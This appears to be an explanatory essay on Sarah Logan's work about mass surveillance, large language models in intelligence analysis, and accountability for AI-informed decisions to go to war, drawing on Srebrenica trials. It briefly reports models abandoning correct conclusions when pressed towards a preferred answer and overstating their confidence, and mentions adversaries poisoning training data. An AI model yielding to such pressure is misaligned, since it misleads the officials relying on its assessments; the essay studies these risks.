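# Sarah Logan on artificial intelligence in intelligence agencies

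## Sarah Logan's career and her early work on data and state power

Sarah Logan is a scholar of international relations at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. She studies how information technology changes the power of states, and has recently written about artificial intelligence in intelligence agencies. She argues that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, worsen two existing weaknesses in intelligence analysis. She also argues that decision-makers can still answer for their choices when they rely on AI systems whose workings nobody can inspect. She has written little on these questions, chiefly three articles (2017, 2024 and 2025) and a short policy brief (2025). The 2017 article is about mass surveillance and predates the language models.

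Sarah Logan worked in intelligence analysis for the Australian government before becoming an academic, and is now a Senior Lecturer in the Department of International Relations at Australian National University, according to the university's *Discussing AI, Automated Systems, and the Future of War Seminar Series*. Her biography at the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, lists research roles in the Australian Parliament and at the Office of National Assessments, then the government's central body for assessing foreign intelligence. According to her Australian National University profile, she received her doctorate in 2014 and returned to the university in 2019, after a fellowship in law at the University of New South Wales. Between those dates she led a project on legal and policy principles for the use of big data in defence, national security and policing. Her book *Hold Your Friends Close*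 (2024) compares British and American efforts against radicalisation.

*AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025) describes the larger project that produced Logan's papers on AI. Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics at ANU, led the project from 2022 to 2025 with a grant from Australia's Department of Defence. The 22 researchers asked what happens when AI enters a state's decision to go to war, which they call a resort-to-force decision. They met for workshops in June 2023 and July 2024, and discussed their draft recommendations with senior officials from four government departments. Erskine sorted the dangers into four groups: the displacement of human judgment, people's tendency to accept computer outputs without question, the opacity of algorithms (the group that includes Logan's brief), and changes to organisations and chains of command.

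Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, point out that AI systems already contribute indirectly to decisions about war, because agencies use them to collect and analyse intelligence.

### Intelligence work and language models

Intelligence agencies collect information and analyse it. They collect it in ways such as intercepting calls, photographing bases from orbit and running human sources. Analysts then turn that information into judgments for government. An analyst might have to tell a minister whether a neighbouring army is about to move, based on one intercepted call, a satellite picture of parked trucks and a report in a provincial newspaper. The newspaper report is open-source intelligence, which agencies draw from publicly or commercially available material.

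A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text in response to requests. Its developers feed it very large amounts of text, called training data, and adjust it until it is good at predicting what comes next. The information an analyst can get from the model therefore depends heavily on its training data.

In Australia, the Office of National Intelligence, which succeeded Logan's old employer, assesses intelligence and coordinates the other agencies. The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation deals with threats at home, the Australian Secret Intelligence Service runs human sources abroad, and the Australian Signals Directorate intercepts communications and handles cyber security. The Defence department has two more bodies, one for imagery and mapping and one for military assessment. An independent official, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS), reviews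 what these agencies do. Australia also shares intelligence with Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States through the Five Eyes partnership.

### The haystack and the panopticon

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents about surveillance by the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ. The documents showed that the agencies were collecting communications data in bulk, from whole populations as well as named suspects. Logan's 2017 article, *The needle and the damage done*, begins with two metaphors people used in the debate over these disclosures.

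Officials liked the metaphor of the haystack, which Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, used to justify the agency's programmes, according to Claudia Aradau's *The signature of security*. Iain Lobban, a former director of GCHQ, gave a British parliamentary committee a more careful version, in which the internet is a hay field and GCHQ collects from the parts that it can reach and that look likely to hold needles. Critics of surveillance preferred the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard in a central tower could see into every cell but prisoners could not tell whether he was looking. The philosopher Michel Foucault later used it to describe modern power, in which people who might be watched at any moment learn to police themselves.

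The two camps disagreed about nearly everything else, but Logan argues that their metaphors share the flawed assumption that more surveillance brings the state more knowledge, and that more knowledge brings it more power. Officials who talk of haystacks welcome that result and critics who talk of panopticons dread it, but neither group asks whether more surveillance does bring more knowledge.

Logan had tried out the argument at a workshop in Sydney in December 2015, where the information-systems consultant Roger Clarke commented on her draft. Clarke (2015) summarizes the doubts she raised at that stage in *Data, Analytics, Values, and Models*. People who think in terms of haystacks assume that needles exist, that finding them requires the whole stack, and that clever technologists will succeed. Logan asked how an agency would define a needle. She noted that the stack can never be complete,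 since many events leave no record or only a partial one, and asked whether false positives, innocent people whom the system flags, would far outnumber the few real finds.

A made-up example shows how serious that last doubt is. Suppose a country of 50 million people contains 500 terrorist plotters, and an agency has a test that catches 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand. The test flags 495 plotters. It also flags about 50,000 innocent people, so roughly one flag in a hundred is genuine, and somebody has to work through the rest. Collecting data on more people makes this worse unless the extra data makes the test more accurate.

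*Data Associations in Global Law and Policy* (Bennett Moses, Johns and Joyce, 2018), the introduction to the journal issue that carried Logan's article, uses her subject as an example of a new kind of relation between people. If one person's data resembles a terror suspect's, that resemblance alone gives an agency grounds for supposition, even if the two people have no social or economic connection.

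### Why more data can make a state anxious

To explain why collecting more records might not produce knowledge, Logan relies heavily on a distinction between information and knowledge from Yaron Ezrahi, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who wrote about science and democracy. Her argument needs only a modest version of it, in which information is the record itself and knowledge is understanding what the record means and having reasons to believe it. An agency can increase its information a thousandfold in a year by buying storage, but knowledge requires interpretation, which does not grow at the same rate.

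Logan takes the idea of legibility, a state's ability to see what is happening among the people and places it governs, from James Scott, who wrote *Seeing Like a State*. Scott sets out the idea in his lead essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Pre-modern rulers knew little about their subjects. When Florence tried to register its population in 1427, only a third of households in the city and a tenth in the countryside declared anything like a surname. States became powerful partly by fixing this with permanent surnames, land registers, standard measures and censuses.

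Each of these devices worked by leaving things out. French tax assessors estimated the size of a house by counting its doors and windows. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony reduced a forest to its yield of saleable timber, then replanted it in straight rows of a single species to match the figures. Yields held up well for nearly a century, but then the soil became depleted and the forests sickened. Legibility had drawbacks, but it gave officials information they could act on.

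Scott's cases suggest why bulk surveillance might break the link between information and power. The officials he describes decided what mattered and recorded only that, whereas an agency that collects in bulk hopes to decide later what matters, so it skips the simplifying step that made the older records useful. Logan concludes that one has to understand mass surveillance in terms of anxiety as well as power. Clarke quotes her draft on "the fragility of power rather than its untroubled exercise". Officials might worry that, once their agency has collected everything it can, they may learn after a successful attack that a clue to it was already in their files.

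Others had noticed this too. At a panel on the anxieties of watchers and watched, recorded in 

In NEW INC's *Surveillant Anxiety*, a speaker remarked that even the NSA and GCHQ had "real anxieties" about having too much data to understand. Logan adds an argument, drawn from Ezrahi and Scott, about why this anxiety should accompany the data and why a bigger budget for collection would not cure it.

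But her argument from illegibility, which draws on Scott, is weaker for metadata than for the content of messages, which someone has to interpret. Much of what the agencies gathered was metadata, the records of which number called which, when, and for how long. This data reached them already simplified, because a phone number, much like one of Scott's surnames, is a standard label that lets a stranger pick out one person among millions.

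Clarke objected instead to Ezrahi's terms, which he thought did not help in understanding the problem. He wanted "less intellectualising and more analysis". He also opposed Logan's call for new metaphors, because he saw a metaphor as only a rough first model and thought researchers needed proper ones. In his view, the trouble starts earlier, with the data. People create each item for some purpose, with limits of definition, accuracy and cost, and an analyst who combines items from many sources inherits all of those limits. He therefore argued that analysts should ask their data providers, or "hay suppliers", for written specifications, and be wary if the suppliers will not vouch for the data. This is a fair criticism of Logan's method, but it supports her conclusion by giving another reason why a large volume of data does not amount to knowledge. Her 2024 article centers on a similar worry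 about the text that companies use to train language models.

### Could machines now find the needle?

The obvious objection is that the argument is out of date, because in 2017 a person still had to read most of what mattered. Erskine and Miller note that machine-learning systems can quickly analyse huge quantities of data and find correlations that no human could, and they cite reports of contractors testing such systems on predicting adversaries' attacks. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic and the data-analytics firm Palantir agreed to make Anthropic's Claude models available to American defence and intelligence agencies, and Palantir promised that the models would "dramatically improve intelligence analyses". If software can turn bulk data into usable knowledge, the first link in the chain holds.

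The objection seems right about volume. A shortage of readers is less of a constraint than it was, so any version of Logan's argument that relies on that shortage is now much weaker.

The false positives are harder to dismiss. In the invented country above, the agency would have to cut the share of innocent people it flags from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand before even half of its flags were genuine. Better software might achieve that, but terrorist attacks are rare, so it would have few past cases to learn from. Aradau adds that security officials expect terrorists to keep changing their methods. No software can recover a conversation that nobody recorded, either. Lobban's version of the metaphor allows for this, since his agency collects only from the parts of the field it can reach.

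It is also unclear whether a machine's output counts as knowledge in the sense Logan needs. Erskine and Miller say that language models merely predict likely text and do not seek the truth, but such a system may still give correct answers, and one can measure how often it does. Clarke raises a more relevant worry, that people may be unable to reconstruct the rationale for an inference made by a neural network, the technology underneath these models. An agency that gets a lead without reasons has to check it some other way. Dover, in *The impact of large language models on intelligence*, sees the analyst's job shifting towards spotting the machine's errors, and warns that adversaries can manipulate even sophisticated systems, which may lead officials to worry about planted clues as well as missed ones.

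The best evidence for the objection would be a record, kept from the start, of the leads that automated analysis drew from bulk data. It would need to cover how many leads proved genuine, how many plots the analysis missed, and whether the same staff would have done better following named suspects. It would also help a good deal if analysts could explain why each lead was sound. Evidence for Logan would be a growing backlog of unchecked leads, or inquiries after attacks that repeatedly find the warning in the agency's own files.

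Outsiders see little of either. According to Clarke, Logan's draft pointed to the lack of evidence that mass surveillance had prevented wrongdoing. But agencies keep many successes secret, and a plotter who is deterred leaves no trace, so the lack of evidence proves less than it seems to. Palantir's promise is the company's forecast about its own product.

Even a good tally would test only half of Logan's claim that states are anxious as well as powerful, because a state could become much better at analysis and stay anxious. If an agency came to trust its automated analysis and then chose to collect less data, that would be good evidence against her. Continued demands for more data would be little evidence either way, since an agency that finds data useful will also want more.

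## Why Logan thinks language models worsen intelligence analysis

An agency that buys a large language model (LLM) usually knows much less about the origins of the model's training text than about those of its own phone-tap recordings, because a company gathered the text for its own purposes. Logan took up this problem in *Tell Me What You Don't Know* (2024), seven years after her article on surveillance. She argues that intelligence analysis already suffers from two shortages and that relying on LLMs would make both worse.

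Information scarcity is a lack of the information an agency needs. Spies have always had this problem because their targets keep secrets. With LLMs, it also arises when agencies cannot obtain or inspect training data, for example because a vendor refuses to show it to them. Epistemic scarcity is a limit on what anyone could learn from the information available. With LLMs, the language and origin of the training text set that limit. An agency that could inspect all of a model's training text would still have epistemic scarcity if nearly all of that text were English-language journalism.

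### The argument step by step

Logan summarises the article in a policy brief for Erskine's project. She does not number her premises, and she leaves the first one unstated, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. An analyst can rely on an LLM's answer only as far as there is reason to trust the data behind it.
2. Commercial firms dominate the collection of data for building LLMs.
3. Those firms have few commercial incentives to cooperate with intelligence agencies.
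4. Agencies therefore cannot easily get the data to build their own models. Nor can they easily check a vendor's data for credibility or for vulnerability to outside interference.
5. Even an agency that had the data would find that much of it comes only from online sources, where English dominates.
6. This limits how truthful the model's judgments can be.
7. Leaders deciding whether to go to war need judgments they can act on ethically and answer for.
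8. So agencies that use LLMs for such judgments intensify both scarcities.

Hila's (2025) theory in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* helps with the unstated premise. He treats the justification for a belief as divided among the members of a group. For example, an analyst trusts a translated intercept because an engineer vouches for the recording and a linguist vouches for the translation. When an LLM produces a claim from its training data, the analyst often cannot tell who, if anyone, checked it.

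### One question about a closed government

Suppose an analyst in Canberra wants to know whether a closed government intends to blockade a neighbour's port. Its senior officials write almost nothing online, and nothing in English. The analyst asks an LLM and gets the answer that the government is bluffing to win trade concessions.

Information scarcity becomes a problem when the analyst asks where that answer came from. Ten writers may each have looked into the matter and concluded that it was a bluff, or one news agency may have run the story and nine websites copied it. Suppose the analyst starts by putting the chance of a bluff at 10 per cent, and each independent report is twice as likely to appear if it is a bluff as if it is not. One report raises the chance to about 18 per cent. Ten independent reports raise it to about 99 per cent, but one report and nine copies leave it at 18. Without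 the training data, the analyst has little way of knowing which figure is closer to the truth.

The closed government might also have planted the story. Engineers call it data poisoning when an adversary slips misleading material into the data that shapes a system. In another brief for Erskine's project, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, lists it among the possible causes of AI errors in decisions about the use of force.

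If the vendor hands over all the training data, the analyst's colleagues can search it, count the copies and look for planted articles. They will probably miss some, but much of the information scarcity is gone. The remaining text is mostly by foreigners writing in English about a government they cannot see into, and the data never included the ministers' own discussions. Because of this epistemic scarcity, the model could summarise outside opinion perfectly and still be wrong about the ministers.

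Secret reporting could fill that gap. An intercepted call between two admirals, for example, might reveal that minelayers have orders to sail. The agency can then give a report of the call to the model through retrieval, in which software searches the agency's files and adds the relevant documents to the analyst's request. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) addresses a related problem with a system that gives an LLM a memory, to help analysts connect seemingly unrelated people and events across huge dossiers.

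Retrieval is the best technical reply to Logan, whose brief discusses training data but not retrieval. It lets the analyst open the cited intercept and check whether it supports the answer. But the model still interprets the intercept using patterns from its training text, so it may mistake a ritual threat for a real one, or the reverse. Retrieval also cannot find information the agency never collected, or a decision that a leader has not yet made.

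### The firms now want the business

Logan's premise about incentives seems less plausible now than when she wrote it. Anthropic's agreement with Palantir in November 2024 was one of several. That same month, Meta offered its Llama models to American defence and national security agencies through partner companies, as Erskine and Miller recount. One partner, Scale AI, built a version called Defense Llama and promoted it for planning intelligence operations and understanding adversaries' weaknesses. In December, OpenAI formed a national security partnership with the weapons company Anduril. Erskine and Miller think it reasonable to assume that the prospect of financial gain motivates the firms.

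The market has grown since. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, points out that smaller states can benefit too, because they can license leading firms' models now that those firms have dropped their bans on military use. Logan's premise is wrong if it means that AI firms see no money in working with governments like Australia's.

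Her conclusion, however, concerns data, and access to a model is different from access to its training data. A typical deal lets officials send requests to a model on a secure network. Meta's approach gives them more, because it releases the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A customer with the weights can run the model on its own computers and train it further, as Scale AI did, but can't simply look up the original documents in them. As Erskine and Miller and Just Security describe them, the deals supply models without promising access to the training data.

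Firms have reasons to keep their training data secret, since it is valuable to competitors and some of it is legally sensitive. Erskine and Miller report that OpenAI and Google have lobbied the American government to treat training on copyrighted works as fair use. Such a company presumably does not want a customer to hold a full list of its training text. A narrower version of Logan's premise therefore still holds: firms have strong incentives to sell models to agencies but weak incentives to let agencies inspect what went into them. Deeks suggests that defence departments use their contracts to secure a right to see data sets and training processes. If big customers tried this and vendors agreed, even the narrower premise would be doubtful.

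Inspecting the training data has limits, because nobody can read trillions of words and a clever forgery may look like any other article. An agency can learn a lot without access to that data by testing the model on questions the agency can already answer. These tests would catch general unreliability, but they would be much less likely to catch a falsehood that an adversary planted about one port in one country. The agency would want to search the data to find such a falsehood.

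### What the Anthropic dispute adds

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon later demanded to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive intelligence work, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

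The two designations were made under different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the case split. A federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful in August 2026. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, which may change that ruling.

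The two sides were arguing about how the Pentagon could use Claude, not about training data, but the dispute still bears on Logan's argument. It shows that a firm may refuse some kinds of cooperation even when refusing loses it business, so commercial incentives don't fully explain what firms do. It also broadens her worry about outside interference. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court's majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see the continued integration of Claude into its systems as a national-security risk, Press Rundown reports. An agency that thinks this way has to worry about the vendor as well as about foreign governments that might poison the vendor's data.

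### How much does English matter?

A model trained mostly on English can still know a lot in other languages. If its training data contained ten trillion words and only 1 per cent were in Persian, it would include 100 billion words of Persian, which would take one person about 760 years to read at 250 words a minute without sleep. A small share can be enough for a language with a large written record, but the share matters more for languages in which people have published very little.

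Practitioners seem fairly comfortable with LLMs' foreign-language skills. Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University, writing in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in June 2026, lists translation and analysis across languages among the tasks that suit AI. If Logan meant that LLMs handle foreign languages badly, her point would be weak by now, at least for the major languages.

Logan has a better point about who wrote the text that models learn from. A model can learn excellent Korean from South Korean websites even if its training data includes nothing candid by officials in Pyongyang, so high scores on exam questions in Korean would do little to rebut this point. A good test would ask models about past decisions by closed governments, giving them only the information available at the time. It would ask in both English and the local language, and compare the answers with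 those of country specialists.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) partly supports Logan's view. It tested models on the early stages of the 2026 Middle East conflict, giving them only the information available at each moment so that they could not recall how events turned out. The models often reasoned well about military posture and material constraints. They were generally more reliable on economic and logistical matters than in politically ambiguous situations with many actors. They first predicted rapid containment and later shifted towards accounts of escalation and exhaustion.

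This fits Logan's argument, since the intentions of a closed government are highly ambiguous. But it does not show that English-heavy data is the cause. Human analysts also find it easier to count trucks than to judge motives, and many of them also read mostly in English.

LLMs may also have a subtler problem that better translation would not fix. A review in the CIA's journal discusses *Language Machines*, in which Leif Weatherby argues that LLMs embed cultural assumptions at scale. In the port example, a model might choose the bluff interpretation because its output reflects an assumption that any government cares about trade as much as an Australian commentator would. Weatherby's argument comes from cultural theory, so it gives analysts a problem to look for but no estimate of how often it occurs.

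### Do authoritarian states have better data?

Logan ends the article by arguing that Western states such as Australia are at an operational disadvantage because authoritarian states can more easily make private firms hand over online data. Erskine and Miller, in *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024), report that her examples are China and Russia. OpenAI has made a similar claim about Chinese developers' "unfettered access to data", but while lobbying for looser copyright rules, so its claim should carry little weight.

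In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of a customer's location records. According to Just Security, agencies maintain that this rule does not apply to data they buy on the open market. US Special Operations Command reportedly bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict such purchases, but the Senate did not take it up.

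So a democracy can buy much of what an authoritarian state would demand. That weakens Logan's claim for the United States, but less so for Australia, which has a smaller budget. Agencies also mostly buy data that matters little to her argument, such as location records, which help them follow a phone but not build a language model or check a vendor's training text. A government that can order a firm to open its archives has an advantage there, whereas Anthropic was able to take the Pentagon to court and won one of its two cases.

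Better access to data has not obviously produced better models, though. Erskine and Miller write that American companies overwhelmingly determine the world's AI capacity and direction.

Logan's point about language suggests that closed governments have a different advantage, which she does not draw out in the brief. Australian politicians argue in public, in English, and on the internet. A closed government could learn a good deal about Canberra from an LLM trained on this material, while Canberra could learn rather little about that government the same way. This advantage would not depend on special powers over private firms. Closed governments have always gained from the openness of others, but an LLM makes the open material much quicker to use.

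### Help with the routine work, and its risks

Much of an analyst's work, such as translating reports, summarising long documents and writing drafts, involves little guessing about what a foreign leader wants. In *Generative AI and Intelligence Assessment*, Devanny, Dylan and Grossfeld (2023) recommended using generative AI as a "co-pilot" for human analysts. War on the Rocks lists summarising and translating foreign texts as likely gains, and Pfaff adds filtering large datasets.

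These uses can reduce information scarcity. If the agency already holds ten thousand hours of calls from the port but has only three linguists who speak the language, a model could produce rough translations of all the calls within days. The linguists could then check the passages that matter against the original recordings, so the agency would have more usable information without having to trust the model's training data very far. Dover describes the modern problem as an abundance of information, where the old one was scarcity. An agency can have both problems if it holds far too many calls but none of them settles the question.

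The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes that analysts use AI to keep a continuous, structured record of the reasoning behind each assessment, which would also make their accuracy measurable. Such a record would address some of Logan's concerns if it showed which claims came from the agency's files and which from the model's training.

Logan concludes that LLMs make analysis worse, but her premises do not quite support this. An agency that buys an LLM still has its informants, intercepts and linguists. Adding a weak source to good ones might bring little benefit, but it should not leave the agency knowing less. To reach her conclusion, Logan must also assume that analysts will rely on the model where they would once have looked for something better, or will fail to notice what it leaves out.

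Practitioners mostly worry about this. Pfaff warns that analysts may give too much weight to AI assessments because they sound authoritative, and may accept them uncritically when short of time. She also fears that AI will push analysts towards mainstream interpretations, and that junior staff will learn less if they have fewer exchanges with mentors. CTC Sentinel (2025), the journal of a counterterrorism centre at West Point, carries a similar warning about overreliance and creativity. According to *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), most analysts get little training in what AI outputs represent or how to evaluate them.

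None of this measures how often analysts in a working agency go wrong because of an LLM, but there is some evidence that the models make the mistake easy. Just Security cites a study in which five LLMs overestimated the chance that their answers were right by between 20 and 60 per cent. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports tests of fourteen leading models on data analysis. The models most likely to reach correct conclusions under neutral conditions were often also the most likely to change them when pressed towards a particular answer. An analyst whose minister hopes that the blockade is a bluff might unintentionally pass on some of that pressure in the wording of a request. An agency that chose its model by accuracy scores alone could end up with one that changes its conclusions more easily under such pressure.

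Pfaff recommends using several models alongside human judgment, so that analysts do not all converge on one answer. This should help with errors peculiar to one model, but it would help less with the gaps Logan describes, because models from different companies may have been trained on many of the same web pages. If five models agree that the government is bluffing, their agreement may come from the same news story and its copies.

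## How to hold decision-makers accountable when AI reasoning is opaque

Suppose an AI model predicted that another government would carry out a threatened blockade. The cabinet sent warships to prevent it, shots were fired, and the threat turned out to be a bluff. Parliament would want to know who decided what and on what grounds, but nobody could fully explain why the model made that prediction. Logan addresses this problem in a 2025 article about decisions to go to war and in a March 2026 seminar, *Certainty and algorithmic accountability in the decision to go to war*. She thinks a country can still hold its leaders accountable by borrowing methods that war crimes judges developed for evidence they could not check themselves.

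Logan takes two terms from the philosopher Theodore Lechterman. Forensic accountability means looking back to link people to their actions and the consequences. Agent accountability means that someone given a task must answer to those who delegated it, as officials answer to citizens. The second often depends on the first, since voters can't sensibly punish a prime minister for a war until they know what the prime minister did.

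### From paperwork to evidence

Logan's argument begins with the records that Western democracies create when they consider going to war. Officials write minutes and memos, and archives keep them. The Truman presidential library, for example, holds more than 500 documents on the decision to bomb Hiroshima. Such records let later inquiries reconstruct how a decision was made.

Logan argues that an AI system that contributes to such a decision leaves no equivalent that a person can read. Explainable AI is a set of methods meant to fill this gap by letting people understand how or why a system produced an output. Logan thinks it has not succeeded so far because the models are so complex, firms protect their trade secrets, and few officials have the expertise.

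She then questions whether the gap needs filling in that way. She regards the assumption that accountability requires transparency, which people in democracies tend to hold, as a product of history. From the late eighteenth century, reformers promoted openness as a safeguard against arbitrary rule, and scholars of society borrowed the ideal of learning through observation from natural science. International politics never worked this way. No shared archive covers the disputes in the South China Sea, for example, so states look for certainty in treaties, espionage and the routines of international institutions.

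Logan's main example is international criminal courts. They have to decide what happened where nobody kept honest records, and what a defendant intended, which nobody can observe. They weigh the evidence until they are certain enough to convict or acquit. Logan reasons that an inquiry can assign responsibility without seeing inside a model, because judges already do so without direct access to past events or a defendant's mind.

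### Three cases from Srebrenica

The United Nations created the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) in 1993. Prosecutors at Nuremberg could use the Nazi state's own files, but the ICTY relied much more on witnesses, graves and technologies new to such courts. Its rules left the judges largely free to decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Logan draws on three trials about the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995, when Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Bosnian Muslim men and boys.

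At the trial of Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general, survivors described the execution sites. Investigators had found shell casings and traces of explosives and human tissue at some of these sites, and experts had analysed the contents of mass graves. The judges valued this forensic work mainly because it supported the survivors' testimony. The prosecution also had aerial photographs from 1995, which supported the forensic work. According to the Leiden Guidelines' *Aerial and Satellite Images*, a guide to how international courts treat such evidence, the photographs helped to show that someone had dug up the bodies and moved them to secondary graves.

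Logan also credits the forensic evidence with helping to establish that Krstić intended genocide. That part of the example is weaker than she suggests, because in 2004 the appeals judges overturned the finding on intent and convicted him of aiding and abetting genocide instead. The graves were excellent evidence of an organised massacre, but much poorer evidence of one man's state of mind. An inquiry into an AI-informed war might have the same trouble, since it could probably establish what output the minister received from the model more easily than how the minister interpreted it.

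In the trial of Vujadin Popović and six other officers, the defence called its own experts to challenge the DNA matching that investigators had used to identify victims. These experts criticised both the methods and the credentials of the people who had applied them. The judges could not have done the laboratory work themselves, but they heard specialists try to discredit it and concluded that the defence experts' analysis had only strengthened the case for the DNA results.

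The third defendant, Zdravko Tolimir, had been the Bosnian Serb army's chief of intelligence and security. The tribunal sentenced him to life imprisonment in December 2012, according to the ICTY's *Zdravko Tolimir sentenced to life imprisonment for Srebrenica and Žepa crimes* (2012). The prosecution used American images of disturbed earth where it believed there were mass graves. The United States had supplied the images on the condition that nobody discuss their sources and methods in court. Tolimir's defence objected that nobody could then prove the images were genuine, but the judges admitted them.

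Logan explains that the court treated the images as self-authenticating, much like a certified paper with an official letterhead. Because the source was known and trusted, the defence had to show that something was wrong with the images. She contrasts this with the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, which refused to admit documents from WikiLeaks because it could not verify them.

The Leiden Guidelines suggest that the judges believed the American government's images largely because other evidence supported them. The government's name may have helped to get the images admitted, but tribunals generally admit images even when their authenticity is in doubt, and give them less weight. In Tolimir's case, expert reports that identified the places in the pictures made up for the missing information about how the Americans had made and edited them. In Popović's, someone had erased dates from some images,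 but the judges still relied on them because extensive expert evidence supported them. *JusticeInfo*'s *Can satellite imagery still prove war crimes?* likewise reports that international courts do not regard satellite images alone as sufficient proof.

### What the three tests would require

Logan derives three tests from these cases: corroboration, contestability and authentication. She describes them in general terms, so most of the detail below about the port is an inference from them.

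Corroboration means support from separate sources. In Tolimir's case, the trial judges combined witness testimony, forensic evidence and demographic data to work out the number of dead, according to the ICTY (2015) summary of his appeal. Logan compares this to the way governments identify who carried out a cyberattack, where they rarely have a document that settles the matter. If a model reported that minelayers were about to sail, the cabinet would want a supporting intercept or photograph that had not passed through the model.

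To make a decision contestable, the government would have to give someone a real chance to challenge the evidence. Logan suggests using competing systems to produce counterfactuals, with people judging the results. An official might use a second model to work out what would follow if the key report about the port were false, then ask the first model's engineers how they had tested it. The official would need access to the system and enough standing to tell the cabinet it was wrong.

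Authenticating evidence requires grounds to trust where it came from. For AI, Logan thinks this means examining the training data's chain of custody, although an agency can inspect that data only to a limited extent. She also borrows a distinction between documents and forensic evidence from Lindsay Freeman, a specialist in digital evidence. Courts usually treat an email or a satellite photograph as a document, but if someone has enhanced or analysed it, courts treat it as forensic evidence, which an expert may have to defend.

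Logan leaves open which category an AI output belongs in. By Freeman's criterion, output from a language model seems fairly clearly to belong with the DNA evidence, because the model transforms everything it takes in. Experts should therefore be available to defend the method behind such an assessment, and it should not get the easier treatment given to the Tolimir images, however reputable the vendor.

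An investigator would also need the exact version of the model, the wording of the request, the documents the system retrieved and the answer as the minister saw it. Someone has to save these at the time, because a vendor can replace a model within months. The judgment against Krstić came six years after the killings at Srebrenica, but the graves were still there when investigators arrived.

In the debate about explainable AI, some researchers look for explanations inside the model. Logan follows Ashley Deeks in preferring an outside description of what the designers were trying to build, what data they used and how they tested it. She also endorses Peters's 2024 argument that calling AI unknowable gives its developers an excuse, whereas treating it as uncertain leaves them with work to do.

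### How far the courtroom analogy goes

The judges could not follow the DNA matching unaided, but geneticists could, and the defence experts knew which steps might go wrong. Nobody can give a comparable account of why a large language model produced a particular answer, not even the engineers who built it. Logan's cases show that judges can cope with a method that is opaque to them, but not that anyone can cope with one that is opaque to everybody.

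This objection is serious, but experts can challenge a system without fully understanding how it works. In *The ethical problems of ‘intelligence–AI’*, Bellaby (2024) describes a program that identified curtains in pictures. Researchers discovered that it looked for a bed first, because most of the curtains in its training images were in bedrooms. Bellaby uses the case to show how obscure these systems are, yet the researchers did find the flaw. An expert could test the port model in a similar way, by giving it a hundred past crises and changing one detail at a time. The cabinet would learn how often the model was wrong and which irrelevant details changed its answers, but still not know for certain why it had given this particular answer.

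The satellite images raise a different problem, because secrecy prevented Tolimir's lawyers from questioning the Americans' methods. A government outside the court's control had set the terms. Logan partly concedes this, and warns that AI firms could also block scrutiny by invoking trade secrets. The problem matters more for a decision to go to war than it did in the courtroom, because investigators could check a photograph of disturbed earth by digging at the site, while a cabinet may have no comparable way to check a model's assessment of a foreign leader's intentions.

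Criminal courts also give the accused the benefit of any remaining doubt. The Leiden Guidelines explain that the International Criminal Court judges who tried the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda found images of limited use if they were taken more than a month after an attack, because the judges could not be sure beyond reasonable doubt that the attack had caused the damage. Giving a prime minister the same benefit would reward opacity, because the more obscure the model, the harder it would be to prove that relying on it was wrong. A parliament could instead require leaders to show that they had adequate grounds for war. Logan's tests could work with either rule, but the choice of rule might decide more cases than the tests do.

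Courts also need a legal standard, as well as evidence, to hold someone responsible. The ICTY could try only certain listed crimes, which did not include starting a war. Even after establishing a model's exact output, a court or parliament would need a standard for judging the minister who believed it. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) addresses this gap for conduct during a war, using the example of AI systems that supported Israeli targeting in Gaza. Scharf and Bazzy would rather have judges adapt two existing doctrines than adopt strict liability, which some scholars favour and which requires no proof of fault. Command responsibility can hold superiors liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish, and accessory liability covers people who assist a crime. Logan's method would help to establish the facts in such a case, but it doesn't replace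 these doctrines.

### When two models agree

A government might try to satisfy the corroboration test by asking a second model. It may also receive a second model's assessment without planning to. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals. Erskine and Miller expect different organisations to build their own AI systems, so that a leader in a crisis could receive competing assessments. Disagreement between the models would at least be a warning, but agreement is harder to interpret if they share training data.

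If two hypothetical models each answer yes-or-no questions wrongly with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong on a given question is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). When each model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, that chance is 1 per cent if their errors are independent, 5.5 per cent if the correlation is 0.5, and 10 per cent if they always fail on the same questions.

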